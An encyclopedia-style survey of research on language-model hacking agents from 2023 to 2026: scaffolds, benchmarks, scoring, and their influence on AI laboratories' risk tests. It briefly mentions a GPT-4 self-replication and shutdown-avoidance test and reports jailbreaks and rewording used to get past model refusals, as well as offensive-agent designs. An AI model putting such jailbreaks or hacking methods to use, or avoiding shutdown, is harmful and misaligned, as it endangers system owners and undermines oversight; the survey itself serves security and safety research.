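# Academic research on language-model hacking agents and its influence on AI risk assessment, 2023–2026

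## What hacking agents are and how a paper's influence can be judged

Since 2023, university researchers have connected language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tools such as a terminal or a web browser and told the models to break into computers, usually ones the researchers had built as targets. An exploitation agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and has instructions to break into a target. Many people outside computer security read the papers, including writers on AI risk, government officials and staff at the AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Those laboratories now publish their own hacking scores in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that they release with their models. The scores are part of their dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could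 cause serious harm.

A laboratory may have planned its tests for hacking ability before the academic papers existed and cited them later because they were convenient, so a citation does not show that a paper prompted the tests. Uptake here means any later use of a research result, whether by citing it, reusing its tasks or copying its method. Agenda-setting is a stronger form of influence, in which a result causes an organisation to test for something that it would otherwise have tested later or not at all. Uptake of the hacking papers is easy to find, but whether they set any organisation's agenda is disputed.

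### The agent loop

Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security* that most language models in use are passive, meaning they answer a prompt and stop. An exploitation agent keeps working in a loop because of its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a plan.

1. The scaffold sends the model a text that contains the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
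2. The model writes a proposed action, for example a request to open a web page or an instruction for the terminal.
3. The scaffold passes that action to the tool, which carries it out on the target.
4. The tool's output, perhaps a page, a file listing or an error message, goes into the record, and the scaffold sends the longer text back to the model.

The model only produces text. Errors matter as much as successes because the model can use a refused login or a crash report on its next turn. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, the model gives up, or the agent hits a limit on steps or time. Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers on the subject in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* and found limits of between 15 and 60 steps, or between ten minutes and 48 hours.

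A working agent can be very small. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes one built in 91 lines of code from four parts: a model, a prompt, a set of tools, and ReAct, an existing framework that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The tools were a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter.

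Larger scaffolds mostly exist to make up for the model's weaknesses, such as limited memory. A model can read only so much text at once, and an attack produces a great deal of it. PentestGPT is an early system for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (da Silva and Westphall, 2024), its builders saw models lose track of the task as a session grew longer, so they divided the work among separate modules for reasoning, writing actions and reading output.

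Planning is another weakness. When Fang and colleagues' small agent wasn't told which flaw to look for, it tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without ever going back to try another. They suggested adding sub-agents, further copies of the model that each pursue one line of attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements: a single agent, a lead agent that starts helpers working in isolation, and a team whose members share a communication channel. They chose the team for their most elaborate networks because its members could coordinate across parts of the network.

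A hacking score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a poor score may only mean that the scaffold was poor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluation results a lower bound because other scaffolding, other prompts or longer runs could reveal more capability. So academics could improve a laboratory's tests by publishing a better scaffold, even if the laboratory would have run them anyway.

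### One-day and zero-day vulnerabilities

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maintainers, wait for a fix and then publish the flaw. Many published flaws receive an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and both the entry and the flaw are called a CVE. Every owner of the software still has to install the fix, and many are slow to do so. Until they do, the flaw is a one-day (or N-day) vulnerability, meaning that it is publicly known but not yet patched on the target. An attacker can start from the published description but often has no instructions and has to work out the steps.

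A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. An attacker has to find the flaw before exploiting it.

Some researchers use "zero-day" more loosely. CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 tasks built on published flaws in web applications, tests agents on the same flaws in two settings. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives a description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it receives only a general statement of what to achieve. A high score in the "zero-day" setting shows that an agent can find a published flaw without a hint, but not that it can find flaws nobody has found. The published flaws may also have been in the model's training data.

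### Three kinds of test

Researchers and laboratories evaluate exploitation agents with capture-the-flag tasks, reproduced CVEs and test networks. OpenAI used all three in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex and kept them for the later GPT-5.5 Instant.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Security teachers and competition organisers had produced thousands of them long before language models, on subjects from code-breaking to web attacks. Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the flag or does not. The score measures skill at separate technical problems, each with a solution its designer intended. OpenAI notes that such tasks cover only pre-scripted attack paths and do not test whether an agent can run a whole campaign. Happe and Cito object that many CTF collections are full of reverse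 engineering and exploit writing, which are the work of security researchers, while professional penetration testers spend more of their time on misconfigured systems and known flaws. Published tasks and their solutions also tend to end up in training data.

To reproduce a CVE, a researcher installs a vulnerable version of real software on an isolated machine and has the agent attack it. This answers the complaint that CTF tasks are toys, because programmers actually shipped the flaw. But the selection of flaws is narrow. Fang and colleagues had to leave out closed-source products, which they could not rebuild, and open-source flaws with incomplete descriptions or dependencies. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less useful to a serious attacker than flaws in operating systems. Exploiting the software is also only part of an intrusion, and the agent does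 not have to choose the target or do anything after the exploit. The two kinds of test also overlap, since some CTF collections, as Happe and Cito point out, are partly built on CVEs.

Test networks, also called cyber ranges, are isolated sets of machines on which an agent has to complete a chain of many steps, such as getting into one machine, finding credentials there and using them on the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built one with 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's reason, quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, was that real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. Of the three kinds of test, this one comes closest to a real intrusion, and the main thing it lacks is an opponent. AISI's networks had no active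 defenders and did not penalize the agent for actions that would set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI says its own networks also contain less clutter than a real network that people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to see.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to measure how much the lack of a defender affects results. Their attacking agent achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives on undefended networks. When they added defending agents, also language models, to the same kind of network, it achieved 0% to 55%. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell cyber ranges or security models, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but one would expect defenders to reduce the attacker's success.

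Real attacks also go wrong in ways that these tests usually don't reproduce. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that works only some of the time and can crash the target machine. In most tests, the researcher just restarts the machine after a crash. OpenAI requires excellent results on all three kinds of test for its "High" cybersecurity rating, but does not consider them sufficient.

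### How five attempts raise a score

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers repeat each task. The median number of attempts was five in the papers Happe and Cito reviewed. Many researchers report pass@5, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in five attempts.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any one attempt. If it attempts each task five times, about 15 of its 50 attempts succeed, or 30%. The chance that it fails all five attempts at a task is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it solves about 83% of the tasks at least once. Its pass at 5 is therefore 83%, with no change in its ability. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its expected pass at 5 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The gap between the two scores shrinks when success depends on the task and not on luck. An agent that always solved three of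 the ten tasks and never the other seven would score 30% on both.

In the best-known result in this literature, Fang and colleagues reported that their agent exploited 87% of the flaws in their set when allowed five attempts at each, a measure called "pass at 5". They also reported that it succeeded in 40% of all runs. The 87% figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the 40% figure when a defender would spot a failed attempt.

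Laboratories measure success differently for different tests, sometimes within one document. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported pass@12 on CTF tasks but the single-attempt rate on CVE-Bench, where it wanted to measure consistency. On its test networks, it counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. An agent with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass such a scenario more often than not.

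### Four checks of influence

Public health researchers have thought about the influence of papers for longer than AI researchers have. In *Does citation matter?* (2018), Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues examined how 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales, Australia, used research. They distinguish three uses. Research can shape a decision directly (instrumental use), change how officials understand a problem (conceptual use), or be cited to support a decision that officials made for other reasons (symbolic use). They often could not tell from the documents alone which had happened, because a citation showed little more than that the paper was accessible and relevant.

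A paper's fame also makes its influence harder to judge. *Uncovering drivers of climate research in policy with pretrained language models* compares climate papers that policy documents cited with similar papers that they did not. The papers cited in policy already had 24 academic citations on average, and the others had 6.6. Officials seem to favor papers that academics already cite. In the hacking literature, Happe and Cito found two papers from 2023 that all the others in their review cited, one of which they had written. A policy writer who needs a single reference for the claim that AI can hack will probably choose a famous paper, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. Four checks give better evidence of influence than a citation count.

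The order of events is the easiest evidence to check, but it can only rule influence out. If a laboratory was testing for hacking before a paper came out, the paper did not start that testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI systems since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so no paper from 2024 can have started that work, although one could have changed what AISI tested next. If the paper came first, that is only weak evidence of influence, because the researchers and the laboratory may both have been reacting to the same new model. Publication dates can also mislead, because a laboratory may already know a paper's findings when it comes out. Fang and colleagues, for example, told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

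An acknowledgement in a later document is stronger evidence of influence when it is specific. Newson and colleagues found a state plan whose writers said they had adapted a children's health programme from an existing one and cited the research behind it, which is good evidence of derivation. The same plan cited a 1988 study for a general remark about parents, which shows only that somebody had the reference. A missing citation is weak evidence that research had no influence, because officials used findings without naming a source or took them from reviews. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* also warns that policymakers do not always cite the evidence that informed them.

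Reuse of a paper's tasks or code is stronger evidence of influence, because running a benchmark is a deliberate choice. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks on GPT-5.2-Codex, so outside researchers supplied part of the test. OpenAI might have tested the model's hacking ability without them, since the same system card includes results from a test network that the company developed itself. Copied methods are harder to trace than copied tasks, because two teams with similar agents may both have started from ReAct without reading each other's work.

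The last check is whether a decision would have differed without the paper, and only this check establishes agenda-setting. Good evidence would be a testing plan from before the paper that lacks a hacking test and a revised plan that adds one because of the paper, or an account by someone who took part in the decision. Newson and colleagues concluded that testimony from policymakers may be necessary to settle such questions. Testimony can be unreliable, though, because people forget and like to be generous to researchers they know. Laboratories also rarely publish internal plans, so this check will often be inconclusive, which does not mean that the paper had no effect.

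All four checks depend on telling the academics apart from the people they are supposed to have influenced, which is not always possible. Fang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also been a major funder of AI-safety work, for financially supporting part of their research, and they withheld their prompts from the public version at OpenAI's request. Newson and colleagues met the same difficulty in Australia, where some reports appeared in policy documents because the health department had commissioned them. If a funder was already worried about AI hacking when it paid for a demonstration, the resulting paper is partly a product of the agenda it might later be credited with setting. A doctoral student who builds a hacking benchmark may also join a laboratory or a funder and bring the method along, and this move would not appear in any reference list.

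## The first penetration-testing papers, 2023

Academic work on exploitation agents began within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) credits the PentestGPT team with starting it, but Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, traced the citations back to two starting points, PentestGPT and a prototype from their own group. Both were meant as tools for penetration testers. A third project from 2023, InterCode-CTF, produced a set of security puzzles that Google DeepMind later used to test its own models.

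### A sparring partner for penetration testers

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) asked whether a language model could suggest something else to try when a penetration tester is stuck. They started from a labour shortage, citing an industry survey in which the security workforce grew by 11.1% in a year while the shortfall of staff grew by 26.2%. Professional testers they had interviewed also wanted colleagues who would act as "sparring partners" in this way. Happe and Cito both work at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, and Happe had more than ten years' experience as a penetration tester.

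The researchers first tried the language model as a planner, using AgentGPT and AutoGPT, two early programs in which a model breaks a goal into smaller tasks. AgentGPT listed realistic attacks on the central directory of users and machines that many companies run. AutoGPT drew up a test plan for a real company, with the company's approval, and identified employees on the company's website as possible targets for phishing emails. It refused to send any emails or scan the company's network.

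In the second experiment, Happe and Cito had GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, attack a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. Their script logged in as an ordinary user and instructed the model to become root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. The script ran each command the model proposed, returned the output and asked for the next one. After every step, it also asked the model which weaknesses the output revealed. Attacks of this kind, called privilege escalation, normally follow a break-in, so the agent started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

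Happe and Cito reported that the agent "routinely" gained root access. It usually exploited a configuration mistake that let ordinary users run certain harmless-looking programs with administrator rights. It also often looked for accounts whose password data any user could read. They called it "eerie" to watch such a simple loop take over a machine. GPT-3.5 rarely refused on safety grounds, and small changes of wording made refusals even rarer.

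Happe and Cito did not report a success rate. They ran the script tens of times, and the agent chose different commands and found different weaknesses each time. The results converged only over longer runs or when they pooled several runs. GPT-3.5 also tended to fixate on one aspect of the machine, as inexperienced human testers do.

The agent was weak at attacks that needed several steps. For example, it would ask for a list of programs that run with administrator rights and then not use the list. Happe and Cito concluded that either their script or the model lacked multi-step planning. Their experiment could not show which, because it used one model and one very simple script. The script's memory held only the most recent output that fit into about 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

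The target was also a public practice machine from 2018, so GPT-3.5 may have seen solutions to it in training. But Happe and Cito found signs that the model used what it read, since its suggestions often followed from the previous output. Other suggestions were plausible for any Linux machine and came before the agent had inspected this one.

### PentestGPT and the loss of context

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) appeared in August 2023 and later at USENIX Security, a leading academic security conference. The team first built a benchmark, because earlier ones tended to score only the final break-in, not partial progress. They chose 13 practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two penetration-testing training platforms, and split the standard solution for each into sub-tasks, such as scanning the network or cracking a password. Three certified testers attacked the machines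 independently, and the team adjusted the sub-tasks where a machine had more than one solution. The finished benchmark had 182 sub-tasks.

Plain chatbots did better on individual steps than on whole machines. GPT-4 completed 95 sub-tasks, or 52%, but broke into only 5 of the 13 machines. Google's Bard completed 50 sub-tasks and broke into two machines, and GPT-3.5 completed 42 and broke into one. None broke into either of the two hard machines. The models could choose a suitable tool, interpret its output and spot flaws in source code, but they could not keep track of a whole test.

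The most common cause of failure, with 74 cases, was what Deng and colleagues called the loss of session context. A single scanning tool may produce thousands of tokens, which push early findings past the limit on what the model can read. Deng and colleagues doubted that a larger limit would be enough, because the models also gave too much weight to the latest part of the conversation. The models pursued the most recent idea until they had exhausted it, while experienced testers survey the whole target before choosing what to pursue. The models also made 235 suggestions to guess passwords by brute force, although the standard solutions did not call for it.

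PentestGPT copies the division of labour in a human testing team. It has three modules, each with its own conversation with the model.

1. The reasoning module acts as the lead tester. It keeps a "task tree", an outline of what the test has covered, what it found and what remains to be done. After each result, the module updates the tree and picks the most promising open task. A check rejects any update that alters more than the lowest-level tasks, in case the model has garbled the outline.
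2. The generation module acts as a junior tester. It receives only the chosen task, in a fresh conversation, and turns it first into steps and then into exact instructions.
3. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before the other modules read them.

The tree addresses lost context because it is much shorter than the full record of the test, so the model can read all of it before each decision. Breaking into one practice machine required combining a weakness in the file-transfer service with one in the website. GPT-4 on its own found the first but never connected it to the second. PentestGPT switched between the two services, found that they shared files, and got in.

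Deng and colleagues also removed each module in turn. Performance fell only slightly without the parsing module, but without the generation module the system was barely better than plain GPT-4. Without the reasoning module, which keeps track of the plan, it completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. That was worse than plain GPT-4, so the other modules evidently did not help without it.

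PentestGPT's headline result was a 228.6% increase in completed sub-tasks over plain GPT-3.5. Plain GPT-3.5 completed 42 of the 182 sub-tasks, which implies 138 for PentestGPT. That figure almost certainly belongs to the version running on GPT-4, because the GPT-3.5 version broke into only two easy machines. The increase therefore reflects a better model as well as the scaffold. Deng and colleagues also report a gain of 58.6% over plain GPT-4, which is a fairer measure of the scaffold. Even this may be too high, as 138 is only about 45% more than the 95 sub-tasks they list for plain GPT-4. The GPT-4 version of PentestGPT broke into six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, compared with four and one for GPT-4 alone.

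Deng and colleagues then tried PentestGPT on ten machines that were live on Hack The Box at the time, five easy and five of medium difficulty. The machines were recent, so the model was unlikely to have seen solutions in training. PentestGPT had five attempts at each machine, and one success counted as solving it. Based on the results for each machine, it solved four easy machines and one medium, but the total is given as four in the paper's introduction and six at the foot of the table. Of the 50 attempts, 17 (34%) succeeded.

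Using OpenAI's models cost $131.50, including failed attempts. Deng and colleagues report an average of $21.90 per target, which is the total divided by six. PentestGPT solved five machines, so the cost per solved machine was $26.30.

PentestGPT also solved 9 of 21 puzzles from picoMini, a 2021 capture-the-flag contest. Its score would have placed it 24th among 248 teams, although it again had five attempts at each puzzle.

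None of these costs include the work of the human operator, who carried out every instruction PentestGPT wrote and reported what happened. In the tests of the plain chatbots, the humans were certified testers who were told to follow the model literally, even when it was clearly wrong, and to add no comments. As exceptions, they corrected instructions that would have worked on another version of a tool, used their own expertise to operate graphical programs, and described images in words. PentestGPT also lets its user question and correct the task tree.

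Happe and colleagues class PentestGPT as non-autonomous because a person did the work that tools do in an exploitation agent. Some of the system's success may be due to that person's judgement.

### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF came out of research on programming. In *InterCode*, a 2023 paper from Princeton, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues tested how well models write code when they can run it and see the result, as human programmers do. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of a set of database tasks in one try and 73.7% when it had ten turns with feedback. Near the end of the paper, they proposed CTF puzzles as a harder exercise for the same software. They announced a set of 100 but wrote under limitations that only four were ready.

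The full set of 100 puzzles followed later in 2023 in *Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, with a co-author from the University of Chicago. The puzzles all come from picoCTF, a security contest for high-school students, and are easy by the standards of security professionals. Two of the researchers solved each puzzle on the contest's website, copied its files into an isolated Linux environment and solved it again there to check that it worked. The whole set took them six hours, or about three and a half minutes per puzzle.

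The agent works in a terminal and can run one piece of code in each of its ten turns. It scores 1 if it submits the correct flag and 0 if it runs out of turns. It gets no credit for partial progress, unlike in PentestGPT's benchmark. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles.

| Category | What the player has to do | Puzzles | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | Use basic tools and simple scripts | 33 | 20 |
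| Reverse engineering | Work out what a program does | 27 | 7 |
| Cryptography | Break or undo a weak code | 19 | 4 |
| Forensics | Recover hidden data from files | 15 | 7 |
| Binary exploitation | Make a compiled program misbehave | 4 | 0 |
| Web exploitation | Attack a website | 2 | 2 |

Half of GPT-4's successes were in general skills, which involve little hacking. The set contains almost no web attacks, because the environment had no browser. GPT-4 solved none of the binary exploitation puzzles, but there were too few of them for that result to mean much. So its total of 40 was weak evidence about how dangerous it was, even in 2023.

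Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved tasks only within the first three or four turns. If its first approach failed, it usually repeated the same commands with small changes. Happe and Cito had seen GPT-3.5 fixate on one part of a machine, and Deng and colleagues had seen chatbots exhaust one idea before considering another. The three groups used different targets and scaffolds but found much the same weakness in planning.

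GPT-4 was fast, however. It took ten turns in under 30 seconds, while the researchers sometimes needed 15 minutes for a difficult puzzle. Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but could not get them to reply consistently in a format the software could run.

### A simulated network and a chat experiment

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2023) came from a different tradition, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulation. Before language models, researchers who wanted a program to attack networks usually used this method. The group, from the Czech Technical University in Prague and a university in Argentina, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into such a simulation without further training. The model read the rules and the current state of the game, then chose its next move. According to da Silva and Westphall, it sometimes chose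 impossible moves, and it needed a memory of earlier moves to avoid getting stuck.

Rigaki and colleagues report that their agents won every game without a defender. With a defender, they won 80% of games in an easier scenario and 50% in the hardest. These results matched or beat those of the reinforcement-learning agents. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5. The agents picked moves in a game and did not have to make a real exploit work, so the 100% win rate is weak evidence of how they would perform on real networks. But the experiment did include a defender, which many later and more realistic tests lacked.

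Tann and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test, pasting seven CTF puzzles into three commercial chatbots. According to da Silva and Westphall, a person described each puzzle, followed the chatbot's directions and reported back. All three chatbots helped somewhat, but the researchers had to use jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around a model's refusals.

### How later work changed the results

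Happe and Cito's first paper said that GPT-3.5 "routinely" succeeded. In *LLMs as Hackers*, which they revised until a journal accepted it in October 2025, Happe and colleagues describe those successes as occasional. They also replaced the single practice machine with 12 new ones, each with one planted flaw, and built them from scratch so that no model could have seen the solutions.

GPT-3.5-Turbo exploited 16% to 50% of the flaws, depending on the settings, and GPT-4-Turbo exploited 33% to 83%. A professional tester with seven years' experience exploited 75%, with about five minutes per machine. One existing automated tool solved two machines, and another solved one.

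Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to a human's, which is a little generous. Hints about where to look raised its success rate from 66% to 83%, but the comparison rests on only one human tester, who reached 91% with the same hints. Without hints, the model's success rate doubled from 33% to 66% when the scaffold had it keep a running summary of its findings. At least part of the weakness was therefore in the scaffold, which helps settle a question the first experiment left open and supports Deng and colleagues' diagnosis.

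PentestGPT had the most visible influence on the design of later agents. Within a year, other researchers had adapted its design to work without a human operator. Happe and colleagues describe two such systems from 2024, PenHeal and AutoAttacker, which kept PentestGPT's separation of planning from execution. PenHeal added a module that looks up advice in two hacking textbooks, and AutoAttacker added a memory of attacks that had worked. GPT-4 completed all 14 of AutoAttacker's tasks and GPT-3.5 only three, although the instructions for some tasks gave away much of the method.

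Researchers also moved to harder targets. Happe and Cito went from single machines to a simulated company network. *Cybench* uses professional-level puzzles, whereas InterCode-CTF used puzzles from a school contest. Later benchmarks have also given partial credit, as PentestGPT's did, most recently *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which scores progress on CTF tasks as well as captured flags. The 2023 scores describe GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the scaffolds of that year, and are not estimates of what current agents can do.

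### Why the researchers did it

Most of these researchers wanted better tools for security testers. Deng and colleagues, much like Happe and Cito, argued that penetration testing takes too much manual work and specialist knowledge to keep up with demand. But Happe and Cito wanted to keep a person in the loop, partly because this reduces the ethical problems. Deng and colleagues relied on a person for the time being, but eventually wanted a fully automated system that someone without much security knowledge could set up.

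At least one member of the PentestGPT team had that aim before ChatGPT existed. In the preface to his thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) writes that he began his doctorate in 2020 intending to make an AI that could hack robots better than any human. His purpose was defensive, to find the flaws before criminals do. Companies were also interested. Mayoral-Vilches worked with Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and Deng and colleagues list Amazon's cloud business, Huawei and ByteDance among their industry partners.

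Both groups discussed misuse, but neither gave it as a reason for the work. Happe and Cito argued in a short closing ethics section that attackers would use language models whatever researchers did, so defenders needed to prepare. They noted that models can run on private computers, beyond any company's filters, and estimated that an attacker could adapt one to malicious use for less than $1,000.

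Deng and colleagues discussed misuse in one paragraph, promising ethical guidelines and monitoring of how people use the tool. Because they had published the code, monitoring seems unlikely to stop anyone determined to misuse it. Rigaki and colleagues were mainly interested in comparing methods. *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*, a later post from their laboratory, Stratosphere IPS, presents the work as a test of language models in a field that reinforcement learning had dominated.

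Among these papers, only InterCode-CTF puts concern about misuse first, and Yang and colleagues added that concern late. In June 2023, they presented the puzzles as a demanding kind of programming task and did not mention malicious use. By the end of the year, they opened with the danger that agents could become "malicious cybersecurity actors" and argued that people needed data on what the agents could do. On their poster for a workshop called "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety", they asked whether agents can "perform malicious actions on the digital world with code". The puzzles were the same, so the new framing may owe as much to the audience as to a change of mind.

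Happe and Cito, Deng and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all mention that people could misuse hacking agents, but only Yang and colleagues give this as the main reason for their research. The papers mention the field of AI safety only once, in the name of that workshop. None of them discusses an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, or a catastrophe on the scale that concerns writers on AI risk.

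Happe's group has kept to its original purpose. When Fang and colleagues called puzzle-like targets "toy problems", Happe and colleagues replied that helping the many professionals who work on such problems was worthwhile. In the January 2026 talk *LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe still equated offensive security with penetration testing.

Yang and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation for supporting InterCode, and Mayoral-Vilches thanks Alias Robotics and names a research grant to the company. The acknowledgements don't indicate AI-safety funding either, unlike those of Fang and colleagues in 2024.

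## Cyber tests at AI laboratories and in government plans before the 2024 demonstrations

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for hacking ability before any of the 2023 papers on exploitation agents came out. By the end of that year, staff of three laboratories had helped write a list of dangerous capabilities with hacking at the top, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test for it, and Anthropic and OpenAI had included it in their safety policies. The best-known academic demonstrations began only in February 2024, so they cannot be the reason the laboratories listed hacking as a danger. Testing lagged well behind the promises, however, because laboratories relied mostly on experts' impressions and the example tests in their policies were provisional.

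### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023 as part of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training the model and before it released ChatGPT. It engaged more than 50 experts, from fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity, to red-team the model, which means attacking it or trying to misuse it to find its weaknesses.

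The cybersecurity experts tested whether GPT-4 could help someone find, assess and exploit software flaws. The model could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough for it to read at once, but it was bad at building exploits. Red-teamers also tested social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). GPT-4 was poor at listing suitable targets, but it wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the victim. OpenAI concluded that the model was no improvement on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting a flaw or moving through a network, although it might make some steps of an attack cheaper.

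The experts did test the model, but OpenAI published their findings without a task set, the number of attempts or a score, so outsiders could not repeat the test on a later model and measure the change. OpenAI itself asked for "more robust evaluations" of the risks it had found.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, also tested whether GPT-4 could act as an agent to copy itself to new servers, gather money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. ARC ran the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. Academics built their exploitation agents in much the same way later in 2023. ARC's tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on a server. GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall goal, although ARC did not have the final version of the model and could not train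 it further for the tasks.

People in AI safety were already having a language-model agent attempt parts of a cyberattack before the academic work on penetration testing appeared. ARC did so because it was worried about an AI system escaping human control, a risk that none of the 2023 hacking papers discussed.

OpenAI chose its test areas partly from risks that earlier research had observed in language models, citing a 2021 survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It also admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Published research therefore had some influence on the choice, but this was general research on language models. The card cites no source in its cybersecurity section and does not list Happe, Cito, Deng or Yang among its testers. A year later, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed a Gelei Deng and a Daniel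 Kang, names that also appear on the PentestGPT paper and Fang and colleagues' paper, respectively.

### A list of dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper listed nine such abilities, starting with "cyber-offense", which it described more broadly than anything the academic agents of 2023 attempted. The description included finding and exploiting flaws, making good decisions after a break-in, evading human defenders and automatic detection, and planting subtle bugs in code while working as a programming assistant.

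The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as ARC and several universities and policy institutes. Signing the paper did not commit their employers to anything, but people at all three companies had evidently thought about testing for hacking. They had discussed this at an online session in February 2023, the same month as a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, so the idea was circulating before OpenAI released GPT-4.

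Shevlane and colleagues cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others, for the concern that people could use AI in cyberattacks. The GPT-4 system card was the only source they cited for existing hacking tests. InterCode-CTF, which Yang and colleagues first proposed in June, and PentestGPT, which appeared in August, came too late for them to cite.

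In the paper, Shevlane and colleagues also described Google DeepMind's projects at the time, which tested for manipulation. In one, a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. They mentioned no hacking test at the company, which hints that it lacked one, though they may have left one out.

They also recommend that tasks range widely in difficulty, so that a developer can see a model improving before it becomes dangerous. They suggest keeping some tests private, because public ones can end up in training data and then no longer measure risk.

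### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). They promised to red-team all major public releases of the models in scope and to give "significant attention" to several kinds of risk, including how a model could help people discover security flaws, exploit them or use them in operations (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

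That wording covers most of what academics later demonstrated, but it commits the companies to very little. It specifies no test and no score that would count as dangerous, and it describes the evaluation of models as still "an open area of scientific inquiry". The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. OpenAI, at least, had already done the promised cyber testing four months earlier.

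In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the US government. The order listed a model's potential to find and exploit software flaws automatically as one reason to treat it as a serious security risk. The UK government also covered cyberattacks in a discussion paper on frontier AI that month, and its AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking ability of AI systems since 2023.

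### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its latest model, at level 2. It promised not to deploy a level-3 model until world-class experts had tried and failed to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The experts had to cover cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected each topic to take them at least "many dozens of hours".

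The policy was vaguer about how Anthropic would find out whether a model was dangerous at hacking. For each field, Anthropic planned first to work out who might attack what and how, then to decide which new abilities would make such attacks much more likely, and then to build tests that gave early warning of those abilities. It was already doing this for biological weapons, but for cyber it said only that it expected to work with experts "in the near future". *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged Anthropic to set separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse instead of a single one for all misuse.

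Another part of the policy includes hacking tasks for agents, which Anthropic planned to use in testing whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic developed these tests in consultation with ARC and gave five sample tasks, including exploiting a flaw in a web service on a test machine and spreading to poorly secured machines on a test network. Each task was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, and the model could use about $1,000 of computing per attempt.

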